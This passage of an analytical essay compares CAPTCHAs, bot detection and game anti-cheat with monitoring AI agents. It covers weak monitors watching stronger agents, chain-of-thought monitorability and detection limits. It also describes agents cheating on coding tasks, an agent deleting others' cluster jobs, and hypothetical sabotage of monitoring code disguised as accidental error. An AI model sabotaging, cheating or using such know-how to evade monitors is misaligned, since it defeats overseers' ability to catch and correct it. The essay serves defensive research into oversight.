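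Three benchmarks followed in 2026. *MirrorCAPTCHA* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,095 websites and weighted each puzzle type by how often an agent would meet it. The best general model it reports is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already old by then, and a small model the researchers had trained specially for CAPTCHAs beat it by 9.4 percent. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on ten types of puzzle. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models in November on 125 new puzzles that require a sense of three-dimensional space, such as getting a sofa round the corner of a corridor.

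| Benchmark | Best model | Its success rate | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Open CaptchaWorld*, May 2025 | o3 | 40% | 93.3% |
| *HLL*, June 2026, answer only | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | – |
| *HLL*, June 2026, answer and solving process | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45% | – |
| *TuringSpace*, November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | 94.1% |

Differences in dates and puzzles explain much of the conflict between these results. Newer models have overturned the 2025 result on conventional puzzles. Ding and colleagues describe the existing CAPTCHA benchmarks as largely solved, and all nine models they compared failed less often on *Open CaptchaWorld* than on the team's own puzzles. That would put GPT-6 Astra above 74 percent on *Open CaptchaWorld*, where the best agent 18 months earlier scored 40 percent.

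The 45 percent in *HLL* comes from a stricter version of the test, which counts a correct answer only if the agent's clicks and drags also fit rules about how a solver should proceed. Under these rules, Claude Opus 4.6's score on the same eight puzzle types dropped from 88 to 24 percent. It could still solve the puzzles, so the drop reflects differences in how it solved them, which are what bot detection is meant to identify.

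People still outperform models in *TuringSpace*. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 65.3 percent of the puzzles and Gemini 4 Argon 57.9 percent, and no other model reached half. But these models ran at a medium level of reasoning. At its highest level, GPT-6 Astra solved 83.2 percent of one set of the puzzles, 11 points below the human average. That average is uncertain because it comes from three of the researchers, who had not helped to build the puzzles.

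Von Ahn and colleagues proposed repeating a test to widen the gap between people and machines. With a 20-point gap between people and GPT-6 Astra, a website would need 33 puzzles to admit 95 percent of people and keep out 95 percent of Astra's attempts, even if every attempt were independent. At the average human pace of 33 seconds per puzzle, that would take 18 minutes. The attempts are not independent, however. Given Astra's 74.1 percent success rate, independent attempts would have it solving three puzzles of the same type 41 percent of the time, but it did so 58 percent of the time. Astra solves some types reliably and not others, so repeating a type it can solve does little to keep it out.

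The original design also has a weakness that no choice of puzzle removes. A website needs a program that produces endless new puzzles with known answers, and the same program can produce training data for a solver. Ding and colleagues trained a small open model on 55,000 solved examples from their own generators. Its score rose from 1.6 to 33.1 percent, slightly higher than Kimi K3, an open model hundreds of times its size.

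### What a beaten CAPTCHA is still worth

The best defence of CAPTCHAs is that they add a small cost to abuse, even if they can't tell people from machines. Motoyama and colleagues used email spam as an example. At $1 per 1,000 solutions, a new email account costs the spammer a tenth of a cent. If each message earns about a thousandth of a cent, the spammer loses money whenever the email provider closes the account before it has sent 100 messages. On this view, the CAPTCHA discourages the least profitable abuse and allows time for stronger checks, such as confirming a phone number, which cost more and annoy people more.

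This is correct but incomplete, and AI has not yet made it false. Wang and colleagues found that models solved the easier puzzle types for less than 10 cents each, and they cite estimates that human solvers charged between half a cent and two cents. By late 2025, machines could solve the puzzles, but they were not clearly cheaper than people. On the six hard types, each success cost 10 to 100 times as much.

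But CAPTCHAs also take up honest visitors' time. If an image puzzle takes 20 seconds, a million of them take about 5,600 hours. An evader can have a million solved for $1,000 to $3,000. The tradeoff may be worthwhile for a small forum that nobody would spend money to attack, but that sum is trivial to someone attacking a website with something valuable to steal. It is also hard to see how raising an evader's expenses would help a company that monitors its own agents, since an agent has no profit margin to protect.

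### Monitors that are weaker than the agent

A company that has a weaker model watch a stronger agent also depends on a gap in ability, but here the detector is the less capable of the two. Companies have sensible reasons to do this, since a small model is cheaper to run over millions of sessions and an older one has a longer record of behaving well. For example, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to monitor the more capable Mythos Preview, and the older model did well in most of its tests.

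The arrangement works as long as recognising misconduct is easier than disguising it. This is hard to achieve because, as Motoyama and colleagues explain, the attacker in most security contests produces new material and the defender has to recognise it, which is usually harder. CAPTCHAs reversed these roles. The website produced the puzzles and the evader had to recognise what was in them, which is why websites stayed ahead of automated solvers for years. A monitor is in the defender's usual position, because it has to work out the purpose of code that the agent writes.

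A weaker model can judge a stronger one's work if it has extra information. Ding and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 identify why 380 attempts by the three strongest models had failed. One of those models, GPT-6 Astra, is better at the puzzles than Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5's verdicts matched a human researcher's in 90.3 percent of cases. It managed this because it had the correct solution to every puzzle and could run the puzzle's program to replay what had happened. The result is encouraging for monitors that can check an agent's work against a known answer. It is weaker evidence about catching sabotage, because none of the failing models was trying to mislead the judge, and real engineering work seldom comes with a solution.

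Access to the agent's reasoning helps for the same reason. At OpenAI, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to monitor a more capable reasoning model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. GPT-4o caught far more of the cheating when it could read the stronger model's chain of thought than when it saw only the actions. It hardly needed to understand the code, because the agent often wrote down that it was going to cheat.

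### The need to think in writing

The value of that chain of thought depends on another gap, between what a model can do without writing out intermediate steps and what it can do only by writing them out. Researchers define monitorability as how well a monitor can predict important facts about an agent's behaviour, such as whether it cheated, from the agent's visible reasoning and actions.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from AI companies, universities and safety organisations set out the argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). A transformer, the design behind most language models, performs a fixed number of processing steps for each token it writes. If a task needs a longer chain of steps, each depending on the last, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. To work out a hard enough plan, the model must therefore write text that a monitor can read.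 Models also tend to write out their intentions when they don't need to, but training could remove this habit.

"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" describes the opportunity to monitor models through their written reasoning as fragile. More reinforcement learning could make that reasoning drift away from ordinary language. Developers who penalise bad-looking reasoning may teach models to hide it, and new designs might reason in numbers that nobody can read. The argument that models must reason in writing also applies only to hard tasks. An agent doesn't need to write out its reasoning before copying a password with one short command.

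OpenAI tried to measure this in *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), with 13 evaluations across 24 environments. In some, the researchers change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and test whether a monitor can detect that the hint affected the answer. In others, the monitor has to identify how the model reached its result, or whether the result has a particular flaw. The score is recall multiplied by the share of honest cases that the monitor passes. A monitor with 80 percent recall and a 10 percent false positive rate scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

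The score doesn't account for the base rate, so it can make a monitor look better than it is. A monitor with 90 percent recall and a false positive rate of 0.1 percent would score 0.90, even where misconduct is so rare that nearly all its alarms are false.

Guan and colleagues found that monitoring a model's chain of thought worked much better than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning at the scale then in use had reduced monitorability only slightly. Developers could sometimes match a larger model's performance, and monitor more easily, by running a smaller model that reasoned for longer. Guan and colleagues call the extra computing power this requires a monitorability tax.

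The more recent *TuringSpace* gives a less comfortable result, although Ding and colleagues studied puzzles rather than monitoring. GPT-6 Astra, the best model they tested, wrote an average of 319 tokens of reasoning per attempt, perhaps 240 words. Kimi K3 averaged 24,015 tokens and solved less than half as many puzzles. Across ten models, the better ones tended to write less (correlation -0.75).

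They also ran several models at every level of reasoning, which comes close to a direct test of whether the models need to write out their reasoning to solve the puzzles. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 29.6 percent of the puzzles at its lowest level and 74.4 percent at its highest, so about 60 percent of its successes at the highest level depended on the extra reasoning. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model, solved 67.2 percent at its lowest level and 83.2 percent at its highest, so only about 19 percent of its successes depended on it. However, a model may write something even at its lowest level, and results on puzzles may not carry over to sabotage.

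Long reasoning isn't always a reliable account of what a model saw or did, either. Ding and colleagues examined 293 failed attempts by three open models whose full reasoning they could read. In 74 percent, the model described something that was not on the screen, usually in support of an earlier mistake. In 58 attempts the model worked out the correct solution, but in 36 of those it returned to its first, wrong belief. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5 described following a path to its end but chose a point more than 700 pixels away. These models had no reason to deceive anyone. A monitor that reads "I checked that the backup exists" should still look for the command that ran the check.

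### How a developer would notice

The gap between people and machines has closed on recognition puzzles and is narrowing on spatial puzzles. A weaker monitor falls further behind with every new agent unless the developer replaces the monitor too. Models' need to write things down seems likely to shrink for any fixed task, but the overall trend is harder to predict because models keep taking on harder tasks, which may bring the need back.

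Websites could easily tell when a puzzle had failed. Motoyama and colleagues note that a change in the overall success rate over a few days was a strong sign that somebody was using a new program to solve it. The nearest equivalent for a monitor of AI agents is the number of alarms, which is a poor guide because it falls both when agents behave better and when they hide their misconduct better.

A developer has to test for the gap directly. For weaker monitors, the developer can run each new agent against the existing monitor in simulated attacks before release and compare the monitor's recall with its recall on the previous agent. For the chain of thought, the developer can give the agent dangerous tasks, such as planning sabotage in a test environment, while keeping its written reasoning to a minimum. Once an agent succeeds at such a task without writing much, the developer can no longer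 count on the chain of thought to reveal such behavior, even if every transcript so far has been readable.

Some well-run websites kept a second CAPTCHA ready for when the first one failed. AI developers have no equally good replacement for a readable chain of thought. If they lose it, they can still monitor an agent's actions and internal activity, but they should expect to catch less. They would benefit from deciding in advance which permissions an agent will lose once it no longer needs to reason in writing.

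## Bot detection and the limits of spotting imitation

Once programs could solve CAPTCHAs, website owners relied more on bot detection, which compares each visitor with typical human visitors and known bots. Whether a bot evades detection depends on how well it imitates a person and which human traits it fails to imitate.

### Four kinds of signal

The simplest signal is the network address a request comes from. Websites block addresses with a record of abuse and treat those belonging to data centres as suspect, since few people browse from one. This works badly against AI agents, because many run on the user's own computer and share its address, and some cloud services route their agents through home internet connections. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, sent six agents to websites they had built for testing. Two of the cloud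 services each connected through more than 30 networks, and a reputation service linked at most 2 percent of their addresses to data centres. One of Cloudflare's free defences let through even the simplest scrapers, apparently because the tests came from a university address.

Another signal is the identity a program declares. A browser names itself in every request, and many websites publish a file called robots.txt that lists which pages named programs should avoid. Both rely on programs being honest. Of the three simple scrapers in the same study, only one obeyed the file, and it did so because that was its default setting. An emerging standard called Web Bot Auth lets an agent sign its requests, which makes the agent hard to impersonate, but an agent can still withhold its name by not signing.

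A browser fingerprint takes more effort to collect. It combines traits such as screen size, fonts, time zone and the way the browser opens an encrypted connection. Detectors look for known combinations and for traits that contradict each other. Fayolle and colleagues found that hiding often backfired. Some defences blocked two of the agents, Crawl4AI and BrowserUse, only when their stealth modes were on. Crawl4AI's altered traits contradicted each other, and BrowserUse's stealth service used addresses that were already on blocklists.

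The last signal is behaviour, meaning how a visitor types, scrolls and moves the pointer. In July 2026 Cloudflare, whose network carries more than a fifth of the web, launched Precursor, which tracks this behaviour throughout a visit. It records the rhythm of a visitor's typing but not which keys they press. In *Introducing Precursor*, Elmore and Wolters argue that a bot can look human while ticking a box but has great difficulty doing so for a whole session. Their argument is plausible, but they work for Cloudflare and give no error rates.

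Two of the six agents that Fayolle and colleagues tested, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, got past every defence on the test sites. But the researchers could still tell all six from people, and from each other, by combining network and browser fingerprints. The people they compared used only two laptops, so telling agents from people would be harder on a real website.

### What Cloudflare's traffic figures count

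In June 2026 Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bots were making more requests for web content than people were. Their share was 57.4 percent, according to PPC Land. In March, Prince had predicted that this would not happen until 2027. The Next Web covered the figure under the headline *The web is now mostly bots*.

Cloudflare's web page traffic data covers requests for HTML pages, the documents that make up websites. VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare's Web Page Traffic Data* notes that this excludes video, mobile apps, games and email. Bots made 34.8 percent of all the web requests Cloudflare handled in June and 35.5 percent in the third quarter, according to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which republishes Cloudflare's data.

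Both June figures can be right, because a person's browser fetches a page and then its pictures, fonts and scripts, while many bots fetch only the page. The figures are consistent if people's browsers make about two and a half times as many requests per page as bots do. Neither figure measures the number of visitors, and a single crawler can make millions of requests.

Cloudflare scores each request from 1 to 99, and its statistics count anything below 30 as a bot, according to Cloudflare's *Bot classes*. Cloudflare's *Bot scores* says that most scores come from a machine-learning model that estimates the likelihood that a person made the request. An agent that passes for a person is therefore counted as a person. The bot total can also change when only the detector has changed. On September 24, the bots' share of all requests jumped by about two percentage points, and it rose the same day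 in the United States, Germany and Singapore. TechnologyChecker suspects that Cloudflare had reclassified some traffic. EA's figures for cheating in Battlefield 6 had the same weakness.

### Seven agents and 56 students

In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) measured how far behaviour separates AI agents from people. They built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. Seven browsing agents, including OpenAI's Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Claude for Chrome, each completed 1,000 sessions. Fifty-six undergraduates did every task three times on their own computers. For each session, the researchers recorded 418 browser features and 50 behavioural ones, such as the time between keystrokes. They trained a classifier, also called FP-Agent, to sort sessions into eight groups, one for people and one for each agent.

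With browser features alone, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.82, where F1 combines precision and recall and 1 is perfect. Its main difficulty was that three of the agents had identical fingerprints when they ran on the same machine. With behavioural features alone it scored 0.999, because none of the agents moved the pointer across the page as a person does, three pasted their text, and those that typed did so far faster and more evenly than any student. When the instructions for the forum task asked for typing, only Claude for Chrome changed its method, and it left less than a thousandth of a second between keys.

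None of the agents was trying to hide, however, and the classifier's training data included all of them doing the same tasks. When Wang and colleagues trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, the behavioural score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser features brought the score back above 0.93, but the classifier may partly have been recognising the laboratory's computers, because the agents that ran locally all used the same few test machines while the students used their own.

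The researchers also put the site behind Cloudflare's bot detection. It blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus, while FP-Agent recognised all of them. This is limited evidence about Cloudflare's abilities, because the test used its free service, months before Precursor existed. Manus is on Cloudflare's list of bots that identify themselves, so Cloudflare probably blocked it by name. FP-Agent also had data on these seven agents in advance, whereas a commercial detector has to classify unfamiliar visitors on millions of websites without turning customers away.

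AI models are much harder to recognise by their behaviour when they run on agent software that the classifier wasn't trained on. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) identified which of 14 models was driving a browser from its clicks, scrolls and timing, with F1 scores of up to 0.96. But all 14 used the same agent software, and when that software changed, the classifier did little better than chance. Training on both kinds of software raised the F1 score to between 0.74 and 0.81.

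The researchers also tested whether the classifier could detect that a model was not in its training data. They measured this with the AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. For most models the AUC was somewhat above 0.6. Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to identify when the classifier had been trained on it, but when it was left out of training, the AUC fell below 0.5 on three of the four sets of tasks. A detector that is excellent at recognising known evaders can therefore still be poor at noticing new ones.

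### Same result, different process

How a program solves a problem could also reveal that it isn't human. *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 30 short tasks, most of them classics of cognitive psychology. Three of the four researchers work for Proof of Human, a company in this market that has an interest in the answer.

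One study compared 97 people with 150 runs by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 13 of the tasks, the models' results were statistically indistinguishable from people's. A classifier given only the results of those 13 tasks had an average AUC of 0.55, hardly better than guessing. One given features of how each participant did the task reached 0.88. These features included how often a player in a card game stayed with a deck after winning, how much they explored at the start, and the order in which a participant clicked the squares in an image CAPTCHA.

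The researchers then trained models to imitate people on three of the tasks. One method trained a model to copy individual human choices. The other also trained it to match people's average scores on specific features, such as the rate of staying after a win. For comparison, they used Centaur, a model that other researchers had trained on more than 10 million human decisions in psychology experiments. The table shows the share of sessions that a classifier labeled as human.

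| Model | Features targeted in training | Other features of the same task | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to match features | 66% | 39% | 20% |
| Trained to copy choices | 42% | 34% | 17% |
| Centaur | 44% | 43% | – |

The leading models without such training passed as human at most 20 percent of the time. Training models to match the features helped a great deal when the classifier used those same features, and the largest trained model passed in 90.5 percent of sessions. Most of the advantage disappeared when the classifier used features left out of training. Those features were no harder to imitate in general, since Centaur did about equally well on both sets. On other tasks, the trained models were no more convincing than ordinary ones.

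So imitation was shallow, at least with these methods. That favours a detector whose features the evader doesn't know, but is less reassuring for one whose features are published. Detection in this study was easier than the results suggest because the classifier faced only three simple text-based tasks, and harder because it had never seen an example from a model trained to imitate people.

### Right for the wrong reason

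Detectors can also do well by accident. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four common types of detector to distinguish people from conventional bots, then tested them on 1,025 sessions by an AI agent. Three of the detectors misclassified between 30 and 39 percent of the sessions as human, while the fourth detected the agent in all of them.

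However, the detector had learned to recognise the software that controlled the agent's browser, rather than anything about AI. This software did not produce some of the scrolling and pointer signals that a physical mouse does, and the detector relied on their absence. Choudhary and colleagues call such features "coincidental" and consider the detection brittle. They had also designed several features to capture an agent's habit of pausing to think and then acting in a burst, but these turned out to be unnecessary. When they retrained detectors with a separate category for agents, the detectors caught every agent, but again by recognising the browser software.

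A detector built on a single feature also caught every agent, but only because it labelled every session an agent, including every human one.

The study's perfect detection could also reflect incidental differences in its data. The human sessions came from people solving CAPTCHAs, with no typing or scrolling, while the agent filled in forms and read articles. Detection stayed perfect after the researchers removed the features most closely tied to the tasks, which rules out the most obvious shortcut, but the human and agent recordings still came from separate projects.

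Monitors of AI agents can make the same mistake. Real sabotage is rare, so developers test monitors on simulated attacks, which another model often writes. If these attacks share a style, or take place in projects that look slightly artificial, a monitor can score well by detecting those features instead of sabotage. Developers can check for this by running the monitor on honest sessions from the same artificial projects. If false alarms rise sharply, the monitor has learned to detect the test setting.

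### A ceiling for every detector

Better detectors will find subtler differences between bots and people, but only if those differences exist. Total variation distance (TV) measures how large the difference is. Any pattern a detector could look for occurs in some share of bot sessions and some share of human ones, and TV is the largest gap between those shares for any pattern. If the most revealing pattern occurs in 60 percent of bot sessions and 40 percent of human ones, TV is 0.2. TV ranges from 0, when bots and people behave identically, to 1, when they never produce the same session.

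The total variation distance (TV) between bot and human behavior is the largest difference in the probability of any pattern between the two groups. A detector raising an alarm is one such pattern, so its recall can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. With a TV of 0.2, a detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of people can catch at most 21 percent of bots.

The same reasoning limits the AUC. Anyone can draw a graph of a detector's recall against its false positive rate, with one point for each level of strictness. The area under that curve is the AUC, which is why researchers also call it AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A useless detector follows the diagonal and has an area of one half. A better one rises above the diagonal, but never by more than TV, and it can't go past a recall of 100 percent. Adding up the area under that ceiling gives

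AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues published this bound in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023). With a TV of 0.2, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, no matter how well designed the detector is or how much computing power it uses. They argued that as language models come to write more like people, TV shrinks and the performance of every detector of machine-written text approaches chance.

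The bound also gives a minimum TV for any measured AUC. Rmus and colleagues measured an average AUC of 0.88, so the average TV between people and those models was at least 0.51. In 2026 the leading models still behaved very differently from people, even where they got the same results.

TV depends on what the detector can observe. Additional evidence can raise it but never lowers it, because a detector can ignore whatever doesn't help. In the psychology tasks, a classifier given the results could barely tell people from models, but one given the process could do so much better. An AI developer can read an agent's reasoning, commands and internal activity, so the developer's ceiling on detection is at least as high as that of a website watching the same agent from outside.

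### Many observations of one source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that the low ceiling applies to a single observation. A detector that sees many observations from the same source can add up small differences. If the observations are independent, the total variation distance (TV) for the whole collection approaches 1 as the collection grows.

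Suppose a pattern occurs in 60 percent of bot sessions and 40 percent of human ones. A detector that checks one session per visitor and flags the pattern catches 60 percent of bots and wrongly flags 40 percent of people. If it checks 25 sessions per visitor and flags those who show the pattern in more than half, it catches 85 percent of bots and wrongly flags 15 percent of people. With 101 sessions, it catches 98 percent of bots and wrongly flags 2 percent of people.

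The number of observations the detector needs grows with 1/TV², just as a series of CAPTCHAs has to get longer when machines catch up with people. If the pattern occurred in 51 percent of bot sessions and 49 percent of human ones, the detector would need about 10,000 sessions to do as well. But with enough observations, it can detect any real difference, however small.

Websites have difficulty telling which observations come from the same bot, because a bot may use a new identity on every visit. Precursor partly addresses this by accumulating evidence over a session, so reloading the page doesn't erase it. An AI developer has a much easier task because it knows which model produced each session, so it can treat millions of sessions as observations of one source.

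Still, the developer can only add up differences that keep recurring. Suppose that sabotage shows some pattern 60 percent of the time and honest work shows it 40 percent of the time, but the agent sabotages only one task in 100. The pattern then occurs in 40.2 percent of all its work, so TV falls from 0.2 to 0.002, and a developer who looks only at this pattern needs about a million tasks instead of 100. Even then, the developer learns only that the model sometimes sabotages tasks, not which ones. Mistakes with a common cause, such as a misleading instruction that thousands of sessions share, also break the assumption of independence and make the evidence look stronger than it is.

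### From who is acting to what they do

A bot detector tries to identify what kind of visitor is using a site, but this is becoming less useful, even on the web. Lee and Elmore report in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* that sessions in Precursor's data often pass from a person to an agent and back, as when someone chooses a product and leaves the agent to pay for it. A shop that blocked all such sessions would lose sales, so Cloudflare is moving towards judging whether a visitor's behaviour is abusive, regardless of whether the visitor is a person or an agent.

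A company that monitors its own agents already knows that an agent is acting, and usually which one, and wants to know whether the act does harm. A bot that buys a concert ticket exactly as a person would has succeeded completely, whereas an agent that behaved exactly like an honest agent, including in its effects, would have done nothing wrong.

To steal a password, an agent has to send it somewhere it shouldn't go. The agent can still write tidy code, explain itself politely and work at the same pace as an honest agent. But if the monitor sees that traffic and recognises the password, the total variation distance (TV) between the agent's behaviour and an honest agent's is close to 1 for that act, however good the imitation is elsewhere. The agent can't remove this trace and still succeed, because sending the password is part of the theft.

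The argument holds only if the monitor looks in the right place, can recognise what it finds, and seldom sees honest agents do the behaviour it flags. An agent might disguise what it sends or use a channel that nobody records. Passwords rarely need to leave a company, but agents delete files and stop other programs all day for good reasons. When one of Anthropic's agents deleted other people's jobs on a computing cluster, the commands might have looked routine to a monitor that read nothing else. Only someone who knew who owned the jobs could see that the commands were clearly wrong. In such cases, a developer gains more by giving the monitor that information, such as a list of owners, than by teaching it to recognise suspicious behaviour.

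### Sabotage that looks like a mistake

Sabotage is difficult to detect when honest agents cause the same kind of harm. Programmers and AI models both introduce security flaws by accident, and a deliberate flaw can match an accidental one character for character. The flaw leaves a trace in the code, but if the agent's reasoning also looks the same in both cases, the total variation distance between sabotage and error is zero for that act, and no detector can tell them apart.

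For much of a company's daily work, it hardly matters whether an agent introduced a flaw by accident or on purpose. A reviewer who finds the flaw can fix it either way, and the tests that catch accidental flaws also catch the same flaws when they are deliberate. Protecting against careless agents therefore does a good deal to protect against treacherous ones. The protection is incomplete because accidents fall more or less at random, while a saboteur can choose when and where to introduce a flaw. A company may tolerate one accidental flaw in 100 tasks because most of them are in unimportant places, but it could not tolerate the same number if they were all in the software that supervises its agents.

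A longer record helps answer one question, whether an agent causes more harm than it should. Suppose that honest agents introduce a serious flaw in 1 percent of tasks, and a saboteur in 2 percent. A developer who wants to catch 95 percent of saboteurs, and accepts wrongly suspecting 5 percent of honest agents, needs to check about 1,700 tasks. By then a typical saboteur would have planted 17 flaws and introduced another 17 by accident. If deliberate flaws raised the rate only from 1 to 1.1 percent, the developer would need to check roughly 110,000 tasks.

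These figures assume that somebody finds every flaw and that the developer knows the honest rate is 1 percent. The second assumption may be harder to satisfy. A new model has no version known to be honest that the developer can compare it with. Older models and human programmers have different abilities, so they make different mistakes. If the model has been sabotaging its work at a steady rate from the start, any baseline drawn from its own history will include the sabotage.

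The developer can look at where the flaws occur as well as how many there are. If an agent writes sound code everywhere except in the monitoring system, general carelessness does not easily explain the flaws. The developer could then run the agent many times on pairs of equally difficult tasks, where only one task in each pair involves monitoring. This test, which website owners cannot run on a bot, quickly produces many observations of the same agent. It works only if the agent behaves as it would in real use, so Aonzo and colleagues' warning about programs that recognise a test applies here too.

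If the flaws do cluster in the monitoring code, a longer record makes the developer more certain of the pattern but doesn't explain it. The model might be hostile to monitoring. It might equally have seen little code of this kind in training, or be following a badly worded instruction that applies only to that project. Chakraborty and colleagues' result applies only when the two sources differ in something the detector can observe, so more sessions won't help the developer tell a saboteur from an honest model with a blind spot if both would produce the same record.

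Other kinds of evidence might show whether flaws in a model's monitoring code come from ignorance or sabotage. The developer can correct the instruction or train the model on more monitoring code, and the flaws should stop if ignorance was the cause. The model's reasoning, where it is still readable, may mention a purpose. Neither test is conclusive, because a saboteur could improve after retraining to avoid suspicion, and it could leave its purpose out of its reasoning. Some acts also leave no time for these tests. A single flaw in the right place could disable a safeguard on the day it matters, before there is a pattern of flaws to examine.

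A developer in that position has to decide how to use the agent without knowing its intention. The developer can keep it away from monitoring code, where its record is bad whether the cause was a blind spot or sabotage, and go on using it for work where its record is good. This restriction does little harm if the cause was a blind spot. But if it was sabotage, the good record elsewhere is weaker evidence than it looks, because an agent that only wanted to undermine monitoring would have had no reason to sabotage its other work.

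## What each side learns from the other, and how fast

A detector can become less effective even if no one changes it, because evaders learn what it looks for and stop doing it. How quickly this happens depends on how much each response reveals and how long the detector's owner takes to produce the next one.

### Facebook's four phases

*Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes how Facebook dealt with spammers, fake accounts and phishers, who trick people into revealing their passwords. Facebook's software checked about 25 billion user actions a day. The paper divides the contest with an attacker into four phases.

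| Phase | What is happening | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Facebook has not noticed the attack | Attacker |
| Detect | Facebook has noticed and is preparing a response | Attacker |
| Defense | The response works, and the attacker has not noticed | Facebook |
| Mutate | The attacker has noticed and is changing the attack | Facebook |

After the Mutate phase, the cycle starts again with a new version of the attack. Facebook tried to shorten the Attack and Detect phases and lengthen Defense and Mutate enough that another round would cost the attacker more than it earned.

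In one phishing campaign, the software didn't detect the attack until its eighth hour. By then the number of messages had grown rapidly, because the phishers used each stolen account to message its owner's friends. Stein and colleagues therefore cared more about speed than accuracy. They preferred a 2 percent false positive rate today, while an attack affects 1,000 users, to a 1 percent rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. Engineers could add new rules and classifiers without restarting the system.

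A company that monitors AI agents can only partly copy this. Many of Facebook's responses were automatic and mild, such as moving a message to the spam folder, so a false alarm did little harm. If a hasty new rule had a 2 percent false positive rate on 100,000 agent sessions a day, human reviewers would have 2,000 false alarms to check.

To lengthen the Mutate phase, Facebook looked for traits that were hard for phishers to change. Phishers could easily reword a message to get past a text filter, but once Facebook began checking network addresses, they had to send messages through networks of hijacked computers. To lengthen the Defense phase, Facebook hid its response from suspected phishers, who could still see their own messages on the site even though the intended victims could not.

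Facebook also had to find out whether its classifiers were right, which is difficult once the system blocks everything they flag. It left a small group of flagged users alone and checked, for example, whether people rejected the friend requests that a classifier had labelled unwanted. An AI developer could do this with minor misconduct by recording an alarm and letting the agent continue. It would be reckless to do so with an agent that seemed to be copying out passwords.

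### Why Valve and Riot delay bans

An evader who gets no feedback has to guess. In a history of spam filtering published on 150sec, Gautham Koorma describes a 2004 conference talk showing that evasion without feedback succeeded only 0.04 percent of the time. Spammers then found a way to learn which messages people had opened, so they could send thousands of variants and keep the ones that worked. Email programs cut off this feedback when they stopped loading remote images automatically.

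A ban gives a cheat developer the same kind of feedback. If it comes seconds after the developer changes something, it also reveals which change the detector noticed. *Goals and methodology*, an older guide for game developers from Valve, the company behind Counter-Strike and the Steam game store, explains that Valve's anti-cheat system, VAC, marked a cheater's account when it detected a cheat but enforced the ban a few days later. This was partly to keep cheaters unsure whether VAC could detect a particular cheat. By the time a ban arrives, the cheater may have changed settings, installed an update or tried a different cheat. Valve also refuses to tell banned players which program it found, because that information would help cheat developers.

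Riot does much the same with Vanguard. Koskinas explains that blocking a cheating method outright gives its developer an instant result to test against, so Riot lets some known cheaters back into the game for a while, and delays and disguises its response. Writing as mirageofpenguins in */dev* in 2024, he reported that after League of Legends, another Riot game, switched to Vanguard, the number of games a cheater could play before a ban fell from more than 45 to fewer than ten. He said most of the remaining delay was deliberate.

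Riot also measures how long a new cheat goes undetected, and faster bans tend to lengthen that time. When bans come faster, cheat developers learn sooner that they need to update, and Riot then needs time to find the updated cheats. A company that judged its anti-cheat team only by the speed of its bans would therefore encourage the team to reveal too much to cheat developers.

Secrecy also makes users suspicious. In February 2014, players discovered that VAC was examining a record of the internet addresses their computers had recently looked up, and many feared that Valve was collecting their browsing histories. Valve's founder, Gabe Newell, replied that VAC was looking for signs that a cheat had contacted its seller's server, as some paid cheats do to check that the customer has paid. He said VAC ran this check only on the few machines already suspected of running a cheat. The check led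 to 570 bans. It worked for 13 days before cheat developers found a way around it, according to Techdirt's *Valve* (2014).

In a statement quoted in bit-tech's *Valve denies transmitting users' DNS cache*, Newell wrote that Valve did not usually discuss VAC because doing so gave cheaters more opportunities. He made an exception because he thought VAC could be attacked more easily by damaging players' trust in it than by writing better cheats. Valve lost little by explaining the check, since it had already stopped working. The decision would have been much harder if the check had still been catching people.

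### What the delay costs honest players

A cheater keeps playing while a ban is pending. Over ten games of League of Legends against teams of five, one cheater can spoil the experience for up to 50 opponents. PC Gamer's *It looks like Counter-Strike 2 will cancel matches immediately* described how demoralising it is to spend a 30-minute match with an obvious cheater when the game punishes anyone who leaves.

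Valve has since moved towards faster bans. In June 2023, during the Counter-Strike 2 beta, it announced that VAC would ban some cheaters during a match and end the match after the current round, according to Dot Esports' *CS2’s VAC Live system is already banning cheaters faster than ever*. The later version of Valve's guide, *Anti-Cheat Integration*, does not mention delayed bans, but it also no longer describes how VAC detects cheats, so Valve may still delay some bans.

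A sensible compromise would be to ban blatant cheaters immediately and delay the other bans. Instantly banning a player who hits every shot through a wall reveals very little about the detector, because everyone in the match could see the cheating. A delay is more useful when the company has found a cheat through a signal that the cheat's developer doesn't know about.

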